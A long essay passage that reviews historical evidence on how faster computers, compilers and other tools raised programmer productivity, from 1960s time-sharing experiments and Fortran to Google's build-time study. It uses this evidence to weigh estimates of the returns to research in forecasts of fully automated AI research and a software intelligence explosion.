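That review covers five experiments with 212 participants, most of them students. In one of the larger experiments, Gold at MIT divided 60 students into two matched groups and gave them an open-ended problem involving a simulation of the construction industry, which took them 15 to 20 hours. Both groups used an IBM 7094, but one used time-sharing while the other submitted batch jobs and waited about six hours for results during the day and ten overnight. Gold found that the two systems cost about the same to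 use, but the time-sharing students performed much better. Time-sharing would probably have cost less if those students had stopped once they matched the batch group. Counting only hours or dollars would have missed most of this gain, because the students used faster access to produce better answers.

### Response times at IBM

By the late 1970s many programmers had terminals and waited a few seconds for the computer to respond to each command. In *The Economic Value of Rapid Response Time*, Doherty and Thadhani (1982), two IBM engineers, argued that even delays of up to two seconds did harm. Designers had assumed that such delays were harmless because people used them to think. Thadhani had found that programmers completed about 180 commands an hour when the computer took 3 seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds.

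Less waiting explains only a small part of this increase. With a 3-second response time, each command took 20 seconds, of which the programmer spent 17 reading, thinking and typing. If the programmer had kept to 17 seconds, a response time of 0.3 seconds would have raised the rate by only 16%, to 208 commands an hour. But the programmer's own time also fell, to 9.4 seconds. Doherty's explanation was that people hold a short sequence of actions in mind, and a delay makes them lose it and think it through again.

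Someone can type twice as many commands per hour without writing twice as much software, so it is better to measure the finished software, as a project at IBM's laboratory in Portsmouth, England, did. Managers gave every programmer a terminal with a fast connection, which cut the average response time from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. Using its usual methods, the laboratory had estimated that the work would take 30.8 programmer-months, but it took 18.7. The team produced 14.4 function points per programmer per month, 58% more than the 9.1 on a similar project six months earlier. Testers also found fewer than half as many faults per function point.

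Saving a second and a half per command seems unlikely to explain the whole 58% gain. The test covered one team on one project. The programmers had their own terminals as well as faster responses, and management hoped the test would succeed. IBM also sold the computers that companies would need to get the same benefit. Faster responses plausibly helped, but the choice of project and the programmers' enthusiasm could easily account for much of the gain.

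Doherty and Thadhani also report figures from a computer centre at the US National Institutes of Health, where people used the system for programming, word processing and other tasks. As the number of simultaneous users rose from 300 to almost 400, the average response time reached 4 seconds and the average session grew from 32 minutes to 48. People still issued about 90 commands per session, so they were doing the same work more slowly. The centre estimated that the lost time cost $900,000 a month, fifteen times the extra cost of a processor that would restore fast responses.

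People can make some use of a delay, though. In *Initial Experiments on the Effects of System Delay on On-Line Problem-Solving*, Morfield, Wiesen and colleagues (1969) solved problems on a computer that delayed each result by about 1 to 100 seconds. The four researchers were the only subjects. In the simplest task, they adjusted a line on a screen until it ran between two curves. Excluding waiting time, they finished this task faster when delays were longer, because they planned their next move while they waited. They also seemed to need slightly fewer commands. But on more realistic problems, long delays increased the time they spent working, even with waiting time excluded, which suggests that the delays distracted them.

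### Build times at Google

Modern programmers usually have fast personal machines but still wait for builds, which turn source code into a working program. Google ran the most careful recent experiment on these waits. *Developer Productivity for Humans, Part 4* (2023), by Ciera Jaspan and Collin Green, reports the experiment, and DX's *Build times and developer productivity* describes the results in detail.

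To decide whether to buy more expensive build machines, Google moved 15% of its developers' builds to upgraded machines without telling the developers. The typical developer's builds became only a few seconds faster. The activity logs showed no change for two months. In the third month, developers with the faster machines ran an average of one more build a week and submitted 24 more lines of code. They also finished small and medium-sized changes with 11% less active work and 14% less time between the first edit and submission. Google extended the experiment by two months, and the differences persisted. Survey responses also improved. The host of Jaspan and Green's talk *Understanding and Measuring Developer Productivity* puts the gains at 5% for satisfaction with build times and for self-reported speed and productivity.

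Eleven percent is a surprisingly large effect for a few seconds. A developer who ran 100 builds a week, each five seconds faster, would save about eight minutes, or 0.3% of a 40-hour week. The researchers think developers gradually adapted to faster builds, which would explain the two-month delay. Chance may also account for part of the effect, since the researchers tracked several outcomes and the 11% applies only to small and medium changes. Still, the experiment had a proper control group and the developers did not know they were taking part, so it deserves more weight than the Portsmouth project.

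Jaspan and Green (2024), in *Measuring Developer Productivity*, report that every improvement in build time helped. The researchers had expected to find a threshold below which developers would stay on task, but there was no such "magic number." When builds were long, however, it took a proportionally larger improvement to make a difference. Developers decided whether to switch tasks based on how long they expected a build to take, and their guesses were often wrong. More predictable builds might therefore save some time without faster machines.

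Other companies have published estimates that depend more on assumptions. GitHub's *The hidden costs of waiting on slow build times* (2022) timed builds on machines of different sizes but assumed how much working time developers lost during each build. Such estimates can help a company choose a machine, but they don't measure how developers respond to a faster one.

### Machine limits in Boehm's cost model

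Cost models give a broader view because they cover whole projects. The best known is COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which Barry Boehm published in 1981. A manager makes a basic estimate of effort from the program's expected size and the type of project, then multiplies it by 15 factors for conditions such as the required reliability and the team's ability. A factor of 1.15 means 15% more work than under ordinary conditions.

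Three of the factors concern shortages of computing power. Two depend on how much of the target machine's processing time and memory the finished program will use. Programmers have to work harder to fit a program into a machine that is nearly full. The USC Center for Software Engineering (2000) gives these values in the manual for a later version, COCOMO II:

| Share of the machine's capacity the program uses | Effort multiplier, processing time | Effort multiplier, memory |
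|---|---|---|
| 50% or less | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 1.11 | 1.05 |
| 85% | 1.29 | 1.17 |
| 95% | 1.63 | 1.46 |

The third factor is the turnaround time programmers experience during development. Boehm, in *Software Engineering Economics*, sets it at 1.00 for a two-hour turnaround and 0.87 for interactive access. In an example, he estimates the cost of 10,000 lines of communications software for an electronic payments network. The basic estimate is

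2.8 × 10^1.20 = 44 person-months.

The 15 factors multiply to 1.35, which raises the estimate to 59 person-months. The program will use 70% of the machine's processing time and 70% of its memory, and programmers will wait two hours for results. Switching to interactive access alone reduces the estimate to 51 person-months (59 × 0.87).

Now suppose the payments network also buys a computer big enough that the program needs less than half of it. In the original version of COCOMO the two capacity factors for this project were 1.11 and 1.06, and both now fall to 1.00. The estimate becomes

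59 × 0.87 / (1.11 × 1.06) = 44 person-months.

Removing all three limits saves about a quarter of the work, so each programmer produces about 35% more. Slightly more than half of that gain comes from the bigger target machine. Only the turnaround limit concerns the development machine, and removing it raises output per programmer by 15%.

Even in an extreme case, where a program uses 95% of both the processing time and the memory available and programmers wait two hours for results, removing all these limits makes programmers only about 2.7 times as productive. Replacing the weakest analysts and programmers on Boehm's scale with the strongest raises productivity more, by a factor of about 4.2.

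The 13% saving in effort from interactive access fits reasonably well with the time-sharing experiment. Boehm cites a 1956 analysis in which testing took half the effort on large projects. If time-sharing cut testing time by 31%, as it did on the equation program, total effort would fall by about 16%. But he also cites a study of 278 business programs in which turnaround time mattered and moving to interactive work had relatively little effect.

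COCOMO's individual factors are rough. Boehm checked the model against 63 projects, and its estimates came within 20% of the actual effort about two-thirds of the time. That error is larger than the effect of interactive access, and 63 projects are too few to estimate each of the model's 15 factors precisely.

### How much a speed-up can reveal

A single small speed-up mainly measures the weight α. The elasticity of substitution, σ, has to be estimated from how quickly the benefit shrinks as compute keeps increasing, so an experiment would need to test several machine speeds across a wide range while people kept doing the same job.

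Suppose a programmer thinks for 30 minutes before each run and then waits two hours for the result. A machine ten times as fast cuts the wait to 12 minutes, and the programmer completes 3.6 times as many runs. Another tenfold increase in speed adds 35%, and a third adds only 4%. However fast the machine becomes, the programmer can't complete more than five times as many runs as at the start. The benefit an experiment finds from faster computers therefore depends heavily on how fast the computers already were.

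Each study covers a narrow part of this range. IBM's response times varied by a factor of ten at most, and Google's upgrade saved a few seconds per build, while compute per programmer grew by a factor of at least several hundred between 1972 and 2003. Joining the studies into one curve would be wrong, because they differed in programmers, tasks and measures of output.

In COCOMO, a larger target machine brings no further benefit once a program uses less than half of the machine's capacity. The 2000 version drops turnaround time from the machine-related factors, presumably because interactive access had become normal. The USC Center for Software Engineering manual says one could question whether limits on processing time and memory still matter, given how much machines had improved, but the model keeps them as factors because many applications expand to use whatever capacity is available.

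The same expansion could explain why programmers still wait for their computers. Some Google developers expect builds to take long enough for them to eat lunch, even though their computers are far faster than those of 1966. Software has grown along with the machines, so a comparison across decades understates how much a faster computer would help with a program of fixed size.

In IBM's data, which cover a short range of response times, the gains grew as the computer got faster instead of levelling off. Cutting the response time from 3 seconds to 2 added 28 commands an hour, while cutting it from 0.6 seconds to 0.3 added 92, because people sped up along with the machine. This could not have continued for long. At a response time of 0.3 seconds, the programmer's own time accounted for 9.4 of the 9.7 seconds per command, so eliminating the remaining delay would have added only about 3% more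 commands an hour unless people worked even faster.

### Waiting for a tool and running an experiment

Programmers usually run builds and tests to check a program they have already written. They can often find mistakes by reading the code instead, as people did in the batch era to save machine time. In AI research, the computation is often the experiment itself, and it produces the measurements the researcher set out to get.

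When responses became faster at Portsmouth, programmers spent less time waiting but used roughly the same amount of processing per function point, a unit of software. An AI laboratory that gained many more researchers but kept the same chips would need to learn more from each unit of computation, and none of these studies tested anything similar.

The nearest evidence is how people behaved when access to the computer was slow. In the 1966 experiment, experienced programmers used 28% less processor time on the equation program and 17% less on the maze under batch processing, the slower condition, perhaps because they thought more carefully before each run. That would be a small example of thought replacing compute. But the differences were not statistically significant, and the trainees used three to ten times as much processor time under batch processing. Even a 28% saving would be tiny compared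 with what a software intelligence explosion would require.

Waiting also affects AI research differently, because a researcher can start several training runs and analyse old results while they finish. Progress therefore depends more on how many informative results come back than on how long each one takes. Almost three-quarters of the time that IBM's programmers saved per command came from their own faster work, which Doherty attributed to the limits of short-term memory. An AI researcher that can store its plans exactly would have little reason to lose its place during a delay, so this part of the gain probably would not carry over.

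Some AI research resembles ordinary programming. Researchers write training code and use short runs to find bugs in it, and getting results from those runs faster should help them much as faster builds help Google's developers. The comparison does not extend to the large run that tests whether the idea works, because finding bugs sooner does not reduce the computation that run needs.

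## Compilers, languages and other tools that automated programming work

Compilers and other tools automated part of programming, whereas faster computers mainly reduced the time programmers spent waiting. That makes these tools the closest historical parallel to partly automated AI research. Fortran made coding five to ten times faster at General Motors, but the cost of a typical program there fell by a factor of only 2.5.

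### What Fortran automated

Before 1954 almost all programmers wrote in machine or assembly language. John Backus, who led the IBM team that developed Fortran, recalls in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* (1981) that computer centres usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and that debugging took up a quarter to a half of the computer's time. Programming and debugging could therefore account for three-quarters of a centre's costs.

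Tools for "automatic programming" already existed, but they slowed the computer down by a factor of five or ten, which wasn't worth it when machine time was so expensive. Programmers had come to believe that nobody could automate the writing of efficient programs. Backus's team feared that customers would reject Fortran if its programs ran only half as fast as handwritten ones, so the team focused mainly on making the compiled programs efficient.

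IBM released the Fortran compiler for its 704 computer in April 1957. Programmers wrote formulas in a notation close to ordinary algebra. The compiler worked out the order of the calculations, where to find each number in memory, and how to allocate the three index registers that the machine used to step through tables of data. Programmers still had to choose a method, write the formulas and judge whether the answers made sense. In 1954 the IBM team had written that Fortran "should virtually eliminate coding and debugging", a claim that John Backus, who led the team, later called hopelessly optimistic.

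*The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* (Backus, Beeber and colleagues, 1957) describes a more modest goal of cutting coding and debugging to less than a fifth of the previous effort. In one example from the paper, a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote a 47-statement program in four hours. The compiler turned it into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first results were wrong, but the programmer found and corrected the faulty statement. By the programmer's estimate, coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus an unknown time for debugging. That is a sixfold saving or more, though Backus and colleagues warn that a single case chosen by a system's developers is seldom a good measure.

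Accounting records give a somewhat lower figure. Backus (1958), in *Automatic Programming*, reports an analysis by the Service Bureau Corporation, which wrote programs under contract. The analysis found that each debugged machine instruction cost about a quarter as much with Fortran as with assembly language. Cost per instruction is a reasonable measure here because both methods produced about the same number of instructions for a given job. But the company compared different jobs, and it may have used Fortran for the ones best suited to the language.

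Ryckman says in *Transcript of Discussant's Remarks* that General Motors found Fortran reduced its programming and coding effort by a factor of 5 to 10, excluding the time spent formulating and analysing the problem. The total cost of people and computer time for programming, compiling and debugging fell by a factor of 2.5 over a large set of programs.

### Later languages and reused code

Other high-level languages brought gains of a similar size. Brooks concluded in *The Mythical Man-Month* that a suitable language could raise productivity as much as fivefold. The book's notes also cite a handbook by E. A. Nelson of the System Development Corporation that reported a threefold improvement, with wide variation between projects.

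Languages are easier to compare when everyone writes the same program. In 2000 the computer scientist Lutz Prechelt published a comparison of 80 programs, written in seven languages, that all turned telephone numbers into words. Programmers who used scripting languages such as Python and Perl took about half as long as those who used C, C++ or Java, and their programs were about half the length. However, the scripting programmers were volunteers who reported their own hours, while most of the others were students in an experiment. The differences between programmers using the same language were also larger than the differences between languages.

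Reusing existing code can save far more time on a particular task. *Giving more tools to software engineers* gives a first-hand example in which adding credit card payments to an online shop took a week. It estimates that the job now takes 15 minutes with the payment service Stripe, a 160-fold improvement if the week was 40 hours. But if the whole shop took 20 weeks to build, saving that week would speed up the project by only about 5%.

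There is much less evidence about reuse across whole projects. Reuse also creates work. According to DeLong, developers now spend much of their time choosing and connecting other people's modules and services.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job. The computer architect Gene Amdahl used the idea to analyse the limits of parallel computing, but it applies equally well to people:

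speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and s is the factor by which it speeds up. Suppose coding takes half of a programmer's time and a tool makes it ten times faster. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, so the speedup is 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Even if coding took no time at all, the programmer's output would only double.

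The General Motors figures fit this formula. If coding became 5 to 10 times cheaper and the total became 2.5 times cheaper, coding must have accounted for between two-thirds and three-quarters of the original cost. This is close to the two-thirds of total cost that Backus and colleagues attributed to preparing problems for the computer, although the General Motors figures exclude the time spent on analysis.

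The fourfold saving at the Service Bureau Corporation applied only to programming and debugging, which Backus puts at half to three-quarters of the total cost of solving a problem in assembly language. The total cost would therefore have fallen by a factor of 1.6 to 2.3.

Tools that automate a smaller share of programmers' work can raise productivity less. According to *Giving more tools to software engineers*, many developers once spent 20–30% of their time reconciling their changes with those of colleagues. Eliminating that chore completely would raise their output by 25–43%.

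### Why fixed shares understate the gains

Amdahl's law assumes people keep doing the same mix of work. But when coding becomes easier, programmers write more code for each decision, adding features, tests and tools that were not worth the effort before.

Suppose a programmer spends 20 hours a week deciding what a program should do and 20 hours coding it, and then gets a tool that makes coding ten times faster. If the programs stay the same, output rises 1.8-fold, and the programmer now codes for less than four hours a week. The programmer could instead keep coding for 20 hours and write ten times as much. That week's work would have taken 220 hours without the tool, which suggests a 5.5-fold gain.

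Amdahl's figure of 1.8 is too low if producing more code relative to decisions has any value. The figure of 5.5 is too high, because nobody would have paid for so much code at the old price. The true uplift depends on how well extra code makes up for less time spent on decisions. With an elasticity of substitution of 1 between the two tasks, uplift is the square root of 10, or about 3.2. With the value of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for research tasks, uplift is about 2.5, and the programmer spends about 12 hours a week coding.

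Ryckman says that programs at General Motors also became larger and more complex, so direct comparisons with the old method were no longer possible. Some programs would probably not have been written without Fortran, so a ratio of hours saved cannot measure their value. One was an early AI program for proving geometry theorems, which its developers expected to need about 16,000 machine instructions. Some people who used Fortran for such work told Backus that writing these programs in machine code would have been virtually impossible.

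As software became cheaper, demand for it also grew. Ryckman estimates that General Motors' computing workload grew at least three times as fast as it would have with assembly language, partly because people outside the programming department learned Fortran. According to Ensmenger and Aspray, the 1967 study that counted 100,000 programmers, a decade after Fortran's release, also found an immediate need for at least 50,000 more. Service bureaus in New York even gave programming work to inmates of Sing Sing prison.

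In the keynote talk *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan estimates that employment in software engineering has risen by a factor of something like 10,000 since the days of machine code. *Giving more tools to software engineers* offers a simple explanation for this kind of growth: a product that is not worth building if it takes 1,000 hours of programming may well be worth building if it takes 100.

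Growth in employment does not measure uplift, because the additional projects are worth less on average than the ones people would have paid for anyway. Programming also expanded while computing was rapidly getting cheaper, so AI researchers with fixed experiment compute would have less room to expand their work than programmers did.

### What Brooks expected to remain

In "No Silver Bullet", Brooks predicted that no single development in technology or management would improve software productivity tenfold within a decade. He divided the work into essential and accidental tasks. The essential tasks are working out exactly what the program must do and how its concepts fit together. The accidental tasks are expressing those ideas in a programming language and fitting them within the machine's limits.

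A compiler lets a programmer write the company wage program in three lines instead of nine, but someone still has to find out how the company pays overtime. Brooks thought that the hard part was specifying, designing and testing the underlying concepts, and that syntax errors were trivial compared with conceptual ones. By Amdahl's law, eliminating accidental work can raise productivity tenfold only if that work takes up at least nine-tenths of the effort, and Brooks did not believe that it did.

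The prediction held for its first decade. In the 1995 edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, with a year of that decade left, Brooks wrote that it seemed safe. The prediction also fits the longer record. Smaragdakis's 40-fold gain on a small program between 1972 and 2003 is about 3.3-fold per decade from all tools and hardware improvements combined. The large project databases show much smaller gains. In the 2026 keynote, Narayanan says that each wave of programming tools increased productivity nearly tenfold. That is close to General Motors' figure for coding alone, but well above the two- to fourfold gains that most comparisons of languages found.

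Over several decades, though, the gains show that a lot of work was accidental. If a job becomes 40 times faster, at least 97.5% of the original time went on work that people could eventually eliminate or speed up. In 1972, much of that work, such as designing a way to store and sort the lines of text, would have looked like real design. But the task came fully specified, so the 40-fold gain is weak evidence of how far tools can reduce the work of deciding what to build, which Brooks considered the hardest part.

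Brooks is also known for Brooks's law, which holds that adding people to a late software project makes it later. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, he argues that this happens because each newcomer needs training and people whose work is interdependent have to coordinate. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 people have 45 possible lines of communication and 100 people have 4,950.

Managers can reduce this cost by dividing up the work well. The Fortran compiler had six main sections, each built by a group of one to three people who had to agree on inputs and outputs only with the groups working on neighboring sections. The 1957 paper has 13 authors, who would have formed 78 pairs, but six sections in a row have only five boundaries. The project still ran very late. Backus recalls that the team told customers it would finish in about six months, and that the estimate stayed at six months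 until they finished more than two years later.

Brooks's law limits how much extra staff can speed up one project at short notice, but it does not limit a whole industry. The number of American programmers has grown about thirtyfold since 1965, and they have largely worked on separate projects. In models of AI research, the parallel-work penalty λ plays a similar role to Brooks's law. Copies of a trained AI system would not need the training that a new employee does, which would remove one of the two sources of delay Brooks identified. They would still have to coordinate, and the penalty would depend on how well they could split research into independent pieces.

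### Two readings of the precedent

Narayanan and a fellow computer scientist, Sayash Kapoor, expect AI to continue the pattern that compilers began. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology, divides software work into deciding what to build, executing the plan, and delivering a product that somebody has tested and takes responsibility for. They think AI speeds up execution but leaves people as the bottleneck in the other two. They cite a 2019 paper in which estimates of the time developers spend coding range from 9% to 61% across studies. By Amdahl's law, instantaneous coding would make developers only 1.1 times as productive at the low end of that range and 2.6 times as productive at the high end.

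The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of automation. A Fortran compiler generated every machine instruction in an ordinary Fortran program, about seven for each statement the programmer wrote, but the programmer still had plenty of work to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect humans to keep a share of the work as AI improves, because once AI can make a kind of decision, every company can delegate it. Companies then compete on the decisions that remain, and software keeps getting more complicated. They note that the United States has tracked programmers separately from software engineers for over two decades. Programmers mainly carry out other people's designs, and their jobs have been disappearing and pay much less than software engineering jobs.

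They also point out that Fortran, COBOL and SQL each raised hopes that people without specialist skills would write their own software, but they go too far in saying that this never happened. At General Motors, engineers outside the programming department wrote Fortran programs, and DeLong says that a huge amount of what people once called programming has moved to workers nobody would classify as programmers. Professional programmers kept their jobs because demand for difficult software grew even faster.

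In his keynote, Narayanan applies the same reasoning to AI research. He expects AI to take over work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model faster, while researchers spend more of their time evaluating systems and deciding what to pursue. He doubts that AI will soon match human creativity, partly because nobody knows how to test creativity well.

The counterargument is that AI systems might take over design and judgement, which compilers never did. Even the best compiler could only translate what a programmer had already decided. An AI system that could choose research questions, design experiments and interpret the results would automate the tasks that limited the gains from earlier tools. The journalist Derek Thompson, setting out the case for superintelligence, observes that a technology able to improve itself in this way would be unprecedented. Cars, for example, did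 not turn themselves into fighter jets. *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* assumes that research tasks will eventually be fully automated. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* expects the effective workforce of each leading laboratory to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI takes on the work.

Under Amdahl's law, full automation can raise output far more than nearly full automation. If AI does 90% of the work instantly, output can rise at most tenfold. At 99% the limit is a hundredfold, and at 100% this limit disappears. Even if AI did the last few tasks only as well as people, but 30 times faster, those tasks would no longer hold up the rest, although the research might still run short of compute for experiments.

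Backus imagined a version of this feedback loop in 1958. He expected progress in machine thinking to improve automatic programming, and better automatic programming to let researchers build larger AI programs. But people still had to make the advances in both fields, so the pace of human research limited how fast the loop could go.

The history of Fortran is also a reason to be less confident about which tasks will always need people. In the early 1950s, programmers thought that writing an efficient program took human inventiveness. A few years later, Backus's team were astonished to see their compiler rearrange calculations in ways they would not have thought of. Experts had misjudged what a machine could do in their own field, and today's experts could make the same mistake about research. But they were right that programming would still need people, as it does after seventy years of better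 tools.

The precedent is therefore good evidence about tools that automate part of a job, but much weaker evidence about systems that could do all of it. Narayanan seems to accept some of this, since in the keynote he defends the comparison with past technologies only "unless and until" there is a break such as recursive self-improvement. In remarks that O'Reilly quotes, however, he did not expect even that to be an exception.

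New evidence may not settle the matter soon. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. People who expected rapid progress tended to see each remaining bottleneck as temporary, while those who expected a plateau suspected that the tasks AI had already automated were unusually easy. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether researchers keep having to take on new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do. They call this pattern the "expanding pie" model, and it describes what happened to programmers after Fortran.

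## How much software progress depended on hardware

Software also improves when it solves the same problem with less computation. Forecasts of a software intelligence explosion rely on this kind of progress, which in several fields has been roughly as fast as progress in hardware. But computers were getting faster at the same time, and some of the software gains may have been impossible without that.

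### Swapping programs and machines

Researchers can separate the two kinds of progress by running old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines. Suppose a problem takes these times to solve:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 1,000 seconds | 50 seconds |
| New program | 100 seconds | 2 seconds |

In this example, the new machine runs the old program 20 times faster, and the new program runs 10 times faster than the old one on the old machine. If these gains multiplied, the new program on the new machine would run 200 times faster than the old program on the old machine. It runs 500 times faster because it makes better use of the new machine, perhaps by using memory that the old machine lacked. The extra factor of 2.5 can't be credited to software or hardware alone.

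*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) describes a real test of this kind on satisfiability (SAT) solvers, which look for a way to make a long logical formula true. The testers ran solvers from 2019 on revived hardware from around 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on a 2019 machine. Other researchers have compared solvers from 2001 and 2020 for linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, such as the cheapest delivery schedule. An earlier review by Robert Bixby concluded that better algorithms had done as much as better hardware to make much larger linear programs solvable.

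Across the fields that Ho and colleagues survey, better algorithms often had the same effect as doubling computing power every one to two years. Hardware improved at a similar rate, since Nordhaus's figure of about 50% a year is a doubling every 1.7 years. Katja Grace reached a similar conclusion in 2013 after studying chess, Go, physics simulations, SAT and mixed integer programming (a harder relative of linear programming). *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) reports her finding that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware.

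Hernandez and Brown also note that these estimates took a lot of judgement. For chess, Grace used published results to estimate how much stronger a program becomes when its computer doubles in speed, then credited software with all the improvement that faster computers did not explain. This method credits software with all of any joint gain, such as the factor of 2.5 in the example.

By one estimate, compilers improved far more slowly than hardware. Smaragdakis proposed his rule for programmers' productivity partly in reply to Proebsting's law, which holds that advances in compilers double computing power every 18 years. *Yannis' Law and Proebsting's law* reproduces the argument for Proebsting's law, which compares how fast typical programs run with a modern compiler's optimisations switched on and off. If the optimised programs run four times faster, and people have worked on optimisation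 for 36 years, then that work has doubled their speed twice, a gain of about 4% a year. Hardware was improving by roughly 60% a year.

The experiment has the advantage of holding the machine fixed, but Proebsting assumed the factor of four instead of measuring it. Later compilers may also have had little room to improve, because the first Fortran compiler was already designed to match handwritten code.

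Even a perfect swap of programs and machines measures only the contribution of the computer that runs the program, not the one used to develop it. If a 2019 solver runs well on a 1999 computer, its users did not need the newer machine, but its developers may have needed it to try out thousands of variations and discard the bad ones.

### Estimating the returns to research

Economists usually describe the search for better algorithms with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth:

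(1/A) × dA/dt = θ A^(−β) I^λ

This is the equation that Whitfill and Wu use, with a general research input I in place of the CES function and β equal to 1 − φ, so a positive β means that ideas get harder to find. The left-hand side is the growth rate of software efficiency, A, and λ again reflects how well researchers can work in parallel. The returns to research are

r = λ/β.

When λ is 1, the equation implies that this ratio is also the number of times efficiency eventually doubles each time cumulative research input doubles.

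A simple estimate of r needs only two numbers. If efficiency grows at a constant rate, the right-hand side of the equation must also be constant, so the growth of I^λ has to cancel the growth of A^β exactly. That gives

r = (growth rate of efficiency) / (growth rate of research input).

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) applies this formula to the American economy. From 1948 to 2014, total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, grew by 1.41% a year, while research input grew by 5.15%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 0.27. A more elaborate statistical model gives about 0.25.

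The table compares that value with the same researchers' central estimates for software, as Forethought reports them. The last column shows what would happen if AI took over all the research and research input grew in proportion to software efficiency. With λ = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
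|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.25 | 8.0 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| SAT solvers | 3.5 | 0.61 |

Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. With the value of r for chess, the next doublings take about 36, 42 and 50 days. Progress slows, but efficiency still doubles seven times in just over a year, a 128-fold gain. With the value for computer vision, the next doublings take about 25, 20 and 17 days. The sum of these shrinking times never exceeds 167 days, so in the equation efficiency becomes infinite within that period. In reality, physical limits would bring r below 1 at some point, but efficiency could rise a great deal before then.

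The estimates are too uncertain to distinguish between these two outcomes. For computer vision, the 5th to 95th percentile range is 0.8 to 2.4. Ho and Whitfill later made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Chan and colleagues report the central values of these new estimates as 1.2 to 1.9. Only one of the three 90% intervals, about 1.1 to 3.2, is entirely above 1.

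Chan and colleagues use averages of these estimates, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, to calculate that full automation would make progress ten times faster within about a year and a half. That figure is less certain than r, because the speed of the acceleration depends on the difference between λ and β as well as on their ratio. If λ were 0.5 and r stayed the same, reaching that speed would take almost four years. A λ above 1 is hard to believe, since it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress.

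The data are rarely good enough to estimate λ and β separately. When efficiency and research input both grow steadily, a statistical model can estimate only the ratio of λ to β. In the American productivity data, the correlation between efficiency and research input is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that this reduces 67 years of data to the equivalent of about three, and they could not reject the hypothesis that research input had no effect on productivity. They note that this problem is common in practice, so an estimate of r usually assumes that research input caused the progress.

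The choice of input affects the estimate of r too. For chess programs, one could count the people who work on the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a new field the narrow count often grows much faster, and the formula then gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues also warn that researchers may leave out an input, such as computing power for experiments.

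### What growing compute does to the estimates

In a report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson start from the estimates for separate fields and adjust them for AI. They think r could be up to twice as high once they count improvements made after a model's main training, such as fine-tuning and better tools, and perhaps twice as high again because AI systems gain new abilities as well as efficiency. This brings their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then cut it to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had growing computing power and researchers in a software intelligence explosion would not.

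The cut for fixed hardware is a judgement, and it determines whether most of the range lies above or below 1. One of their examples, which uses the programming record, shows how large the cut could be. It starts with a study of many families of algorithms, in which the median family improved by 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, programming jobs in the United States grew about 12-fold and computer science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or around 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of about 4.

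That calculation attributes all the progress to labour. Suppose instead that research input is a Cobb-Douglas function of labour and compute with equal weights, and that research computing grew in line with Nordhaus's 50% a year. The combined input grew by about 27% a year, almost exactly as fast as the algorithms improved, so r is about 1. If compute stops growing, additional labour raises the combined input only half as fast, so the value to compare with the threshold of 1 falls to about 0.5. The same record of progress can therefore support a forecast of either a rapid explosion or a slowdown, depending on how much of the progress came from faster machines.

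Eth and Davidson urge particular caution about the figure of 4, and equal weights are only an assumption. But correcting for compute changes newer estimates just as much. Ho and Whitfill consider a Cobb-Douglas function in which compute has a weight of about two-thirds. Holding compute fixed then divides their estimates by three, lowering the central values to between 0.4 and 0.6.

Some models omit this correction. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, uses a default value of about 1.25 for the returns to software research, taken from Erdil and colleagues. According to its documentation, the model reduces algorithmic progress to a single number and ignores that an improvement's benefit can vary with the amount of computation.

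### Why the rates might match

In an online discussion of Forethought's report, Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, pointed to the "strong coincidence" that software and hardware have progressed at similar rates, both before and after deep learning took over AI and in other areas of software. He took this as evidence that the two are complements. If better algorithms are of little use without better hardware, software progress cannot run far ahead of hardware progress.

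This is a reasonable inference, but growing compute can produce matching rates without complementarity. With a Cobb-Douglas function, where labour can always make up for missing compute, steady growth in software efficiency equals

r × [α × (growth of compute) + (1 − α) × (growth of labour)].

If compute grows by 40% a year, labour by 10%, α is 0.5 and r is 1.6, software efficiency also grows by 40% a year. In this example, faster hardware contributes to software progress, but there is no ceiling on how fast software can progress.

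In the CES function, when σ is below 1, research input eventually grows at the rate of whichever input grows more slowly. Computing power grew much faster than the number of programmers, so under strong complementarity, software progress should have followed the number of programmers in the long run, not hardware. Besiroglu's explanation works better if experiments have to grow along with the machines, because compute then stays scarce however much of it researchers have.

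A common cause could also explain the match. When a field becomes profitable or fashionable, organisations hire more researchers and buy more computers. Deep learning gained both after 2012, so software and hardware progress could have sped up together even if neither depended on the other.

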